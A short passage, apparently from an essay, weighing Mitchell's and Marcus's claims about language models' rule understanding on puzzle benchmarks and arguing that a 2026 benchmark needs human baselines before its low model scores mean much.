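Mitchell's claims are easier to prove wrong than Marcus's. A model that solves puzzles by their intended rules should keep its score when someone changes the symbols, and it should state those rules about as often as people do. A model could pass both tests. GPT-5.2 failed the first by a modest margin, and a newer model might pass it.

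She also applied her standard when the result favored the models. The 2025 study reported that they grasped the concepts better than their poor scores on images suggested. The 2026 benchmark won't meet that standard until its designers also test people on it. If most people who solve a puzzle can also repair a broken example and work backwards from an answer, the models' low scores will show a real difference between models and people. If people often fail too, the scores will mainly show that passing five tests in a row is hard.
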